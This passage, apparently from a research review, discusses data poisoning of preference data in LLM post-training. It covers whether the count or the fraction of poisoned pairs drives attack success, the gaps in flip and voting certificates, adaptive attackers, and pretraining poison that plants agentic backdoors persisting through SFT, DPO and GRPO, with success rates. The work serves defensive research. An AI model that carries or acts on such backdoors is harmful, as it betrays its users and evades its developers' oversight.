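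The experiments do not separate the two possibilities well. Pathmanathan and colleagues and Fu and colleagues varied the poison rate within datasets of fixed size, so the fraction and the count rose together. Ghitu and Wicker came closer by poisoning 10% of a preference dataset and comparing one model trained on all of it with a vote of 20 models. Each voting model was trained on roughly the same fraction of poisoned examples but only a twentieth as many, and in the most vulnerable case the attack's success rate fell from 48.9% to 5.7%. This fits the view that the count matters, but voting also suppresses errors that only a few models make. A cleaner test would hold K fixed while N grows, once with a fixed number of epochs and once with a fixed number of steps.

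Until such results exist, a budget should include both K and N. The source of the risk also affects whether the number of corrupted pairs grows with the dataset. The limit for a single contractor stays the same, whereas a constant share of careless annotators corrupts more pairs as the dataset grows.

### Attacks outside every flip certificate

A flip certificate assumes that the texts, the number of pairs and the reference policy stay the same. It therefore does not cover trigger phrases, rewritten responses, added pairs or altered images, which produced most of the strong results above. The voting certificate covers such changes to the preference data, but only up to nine of them.

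Another gap is that attackers may watch a model learn from human feedback and adapt their poisoned data as it does. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) gives separate bounds for this case.

Poison may also enter at another stage of training. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies attacks that span several post-training stages. It notes that group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores a model's own answers with a fixed rule, uses no outside preference labels that an attacker could corrupt. This protects only the GRPO stage. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) follows poison planted in pretraining through the later stages. In one test on 4-billion-parameter models, the attack succeeded 16.2% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 16.4% after DPO and 12.5% after GRPO, with large differences between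 seeds. A second type of pretraining poison almost never worked. When such an attack does work, DPO starts from a reference policy that is already corrupted, even if every preference label is correct.
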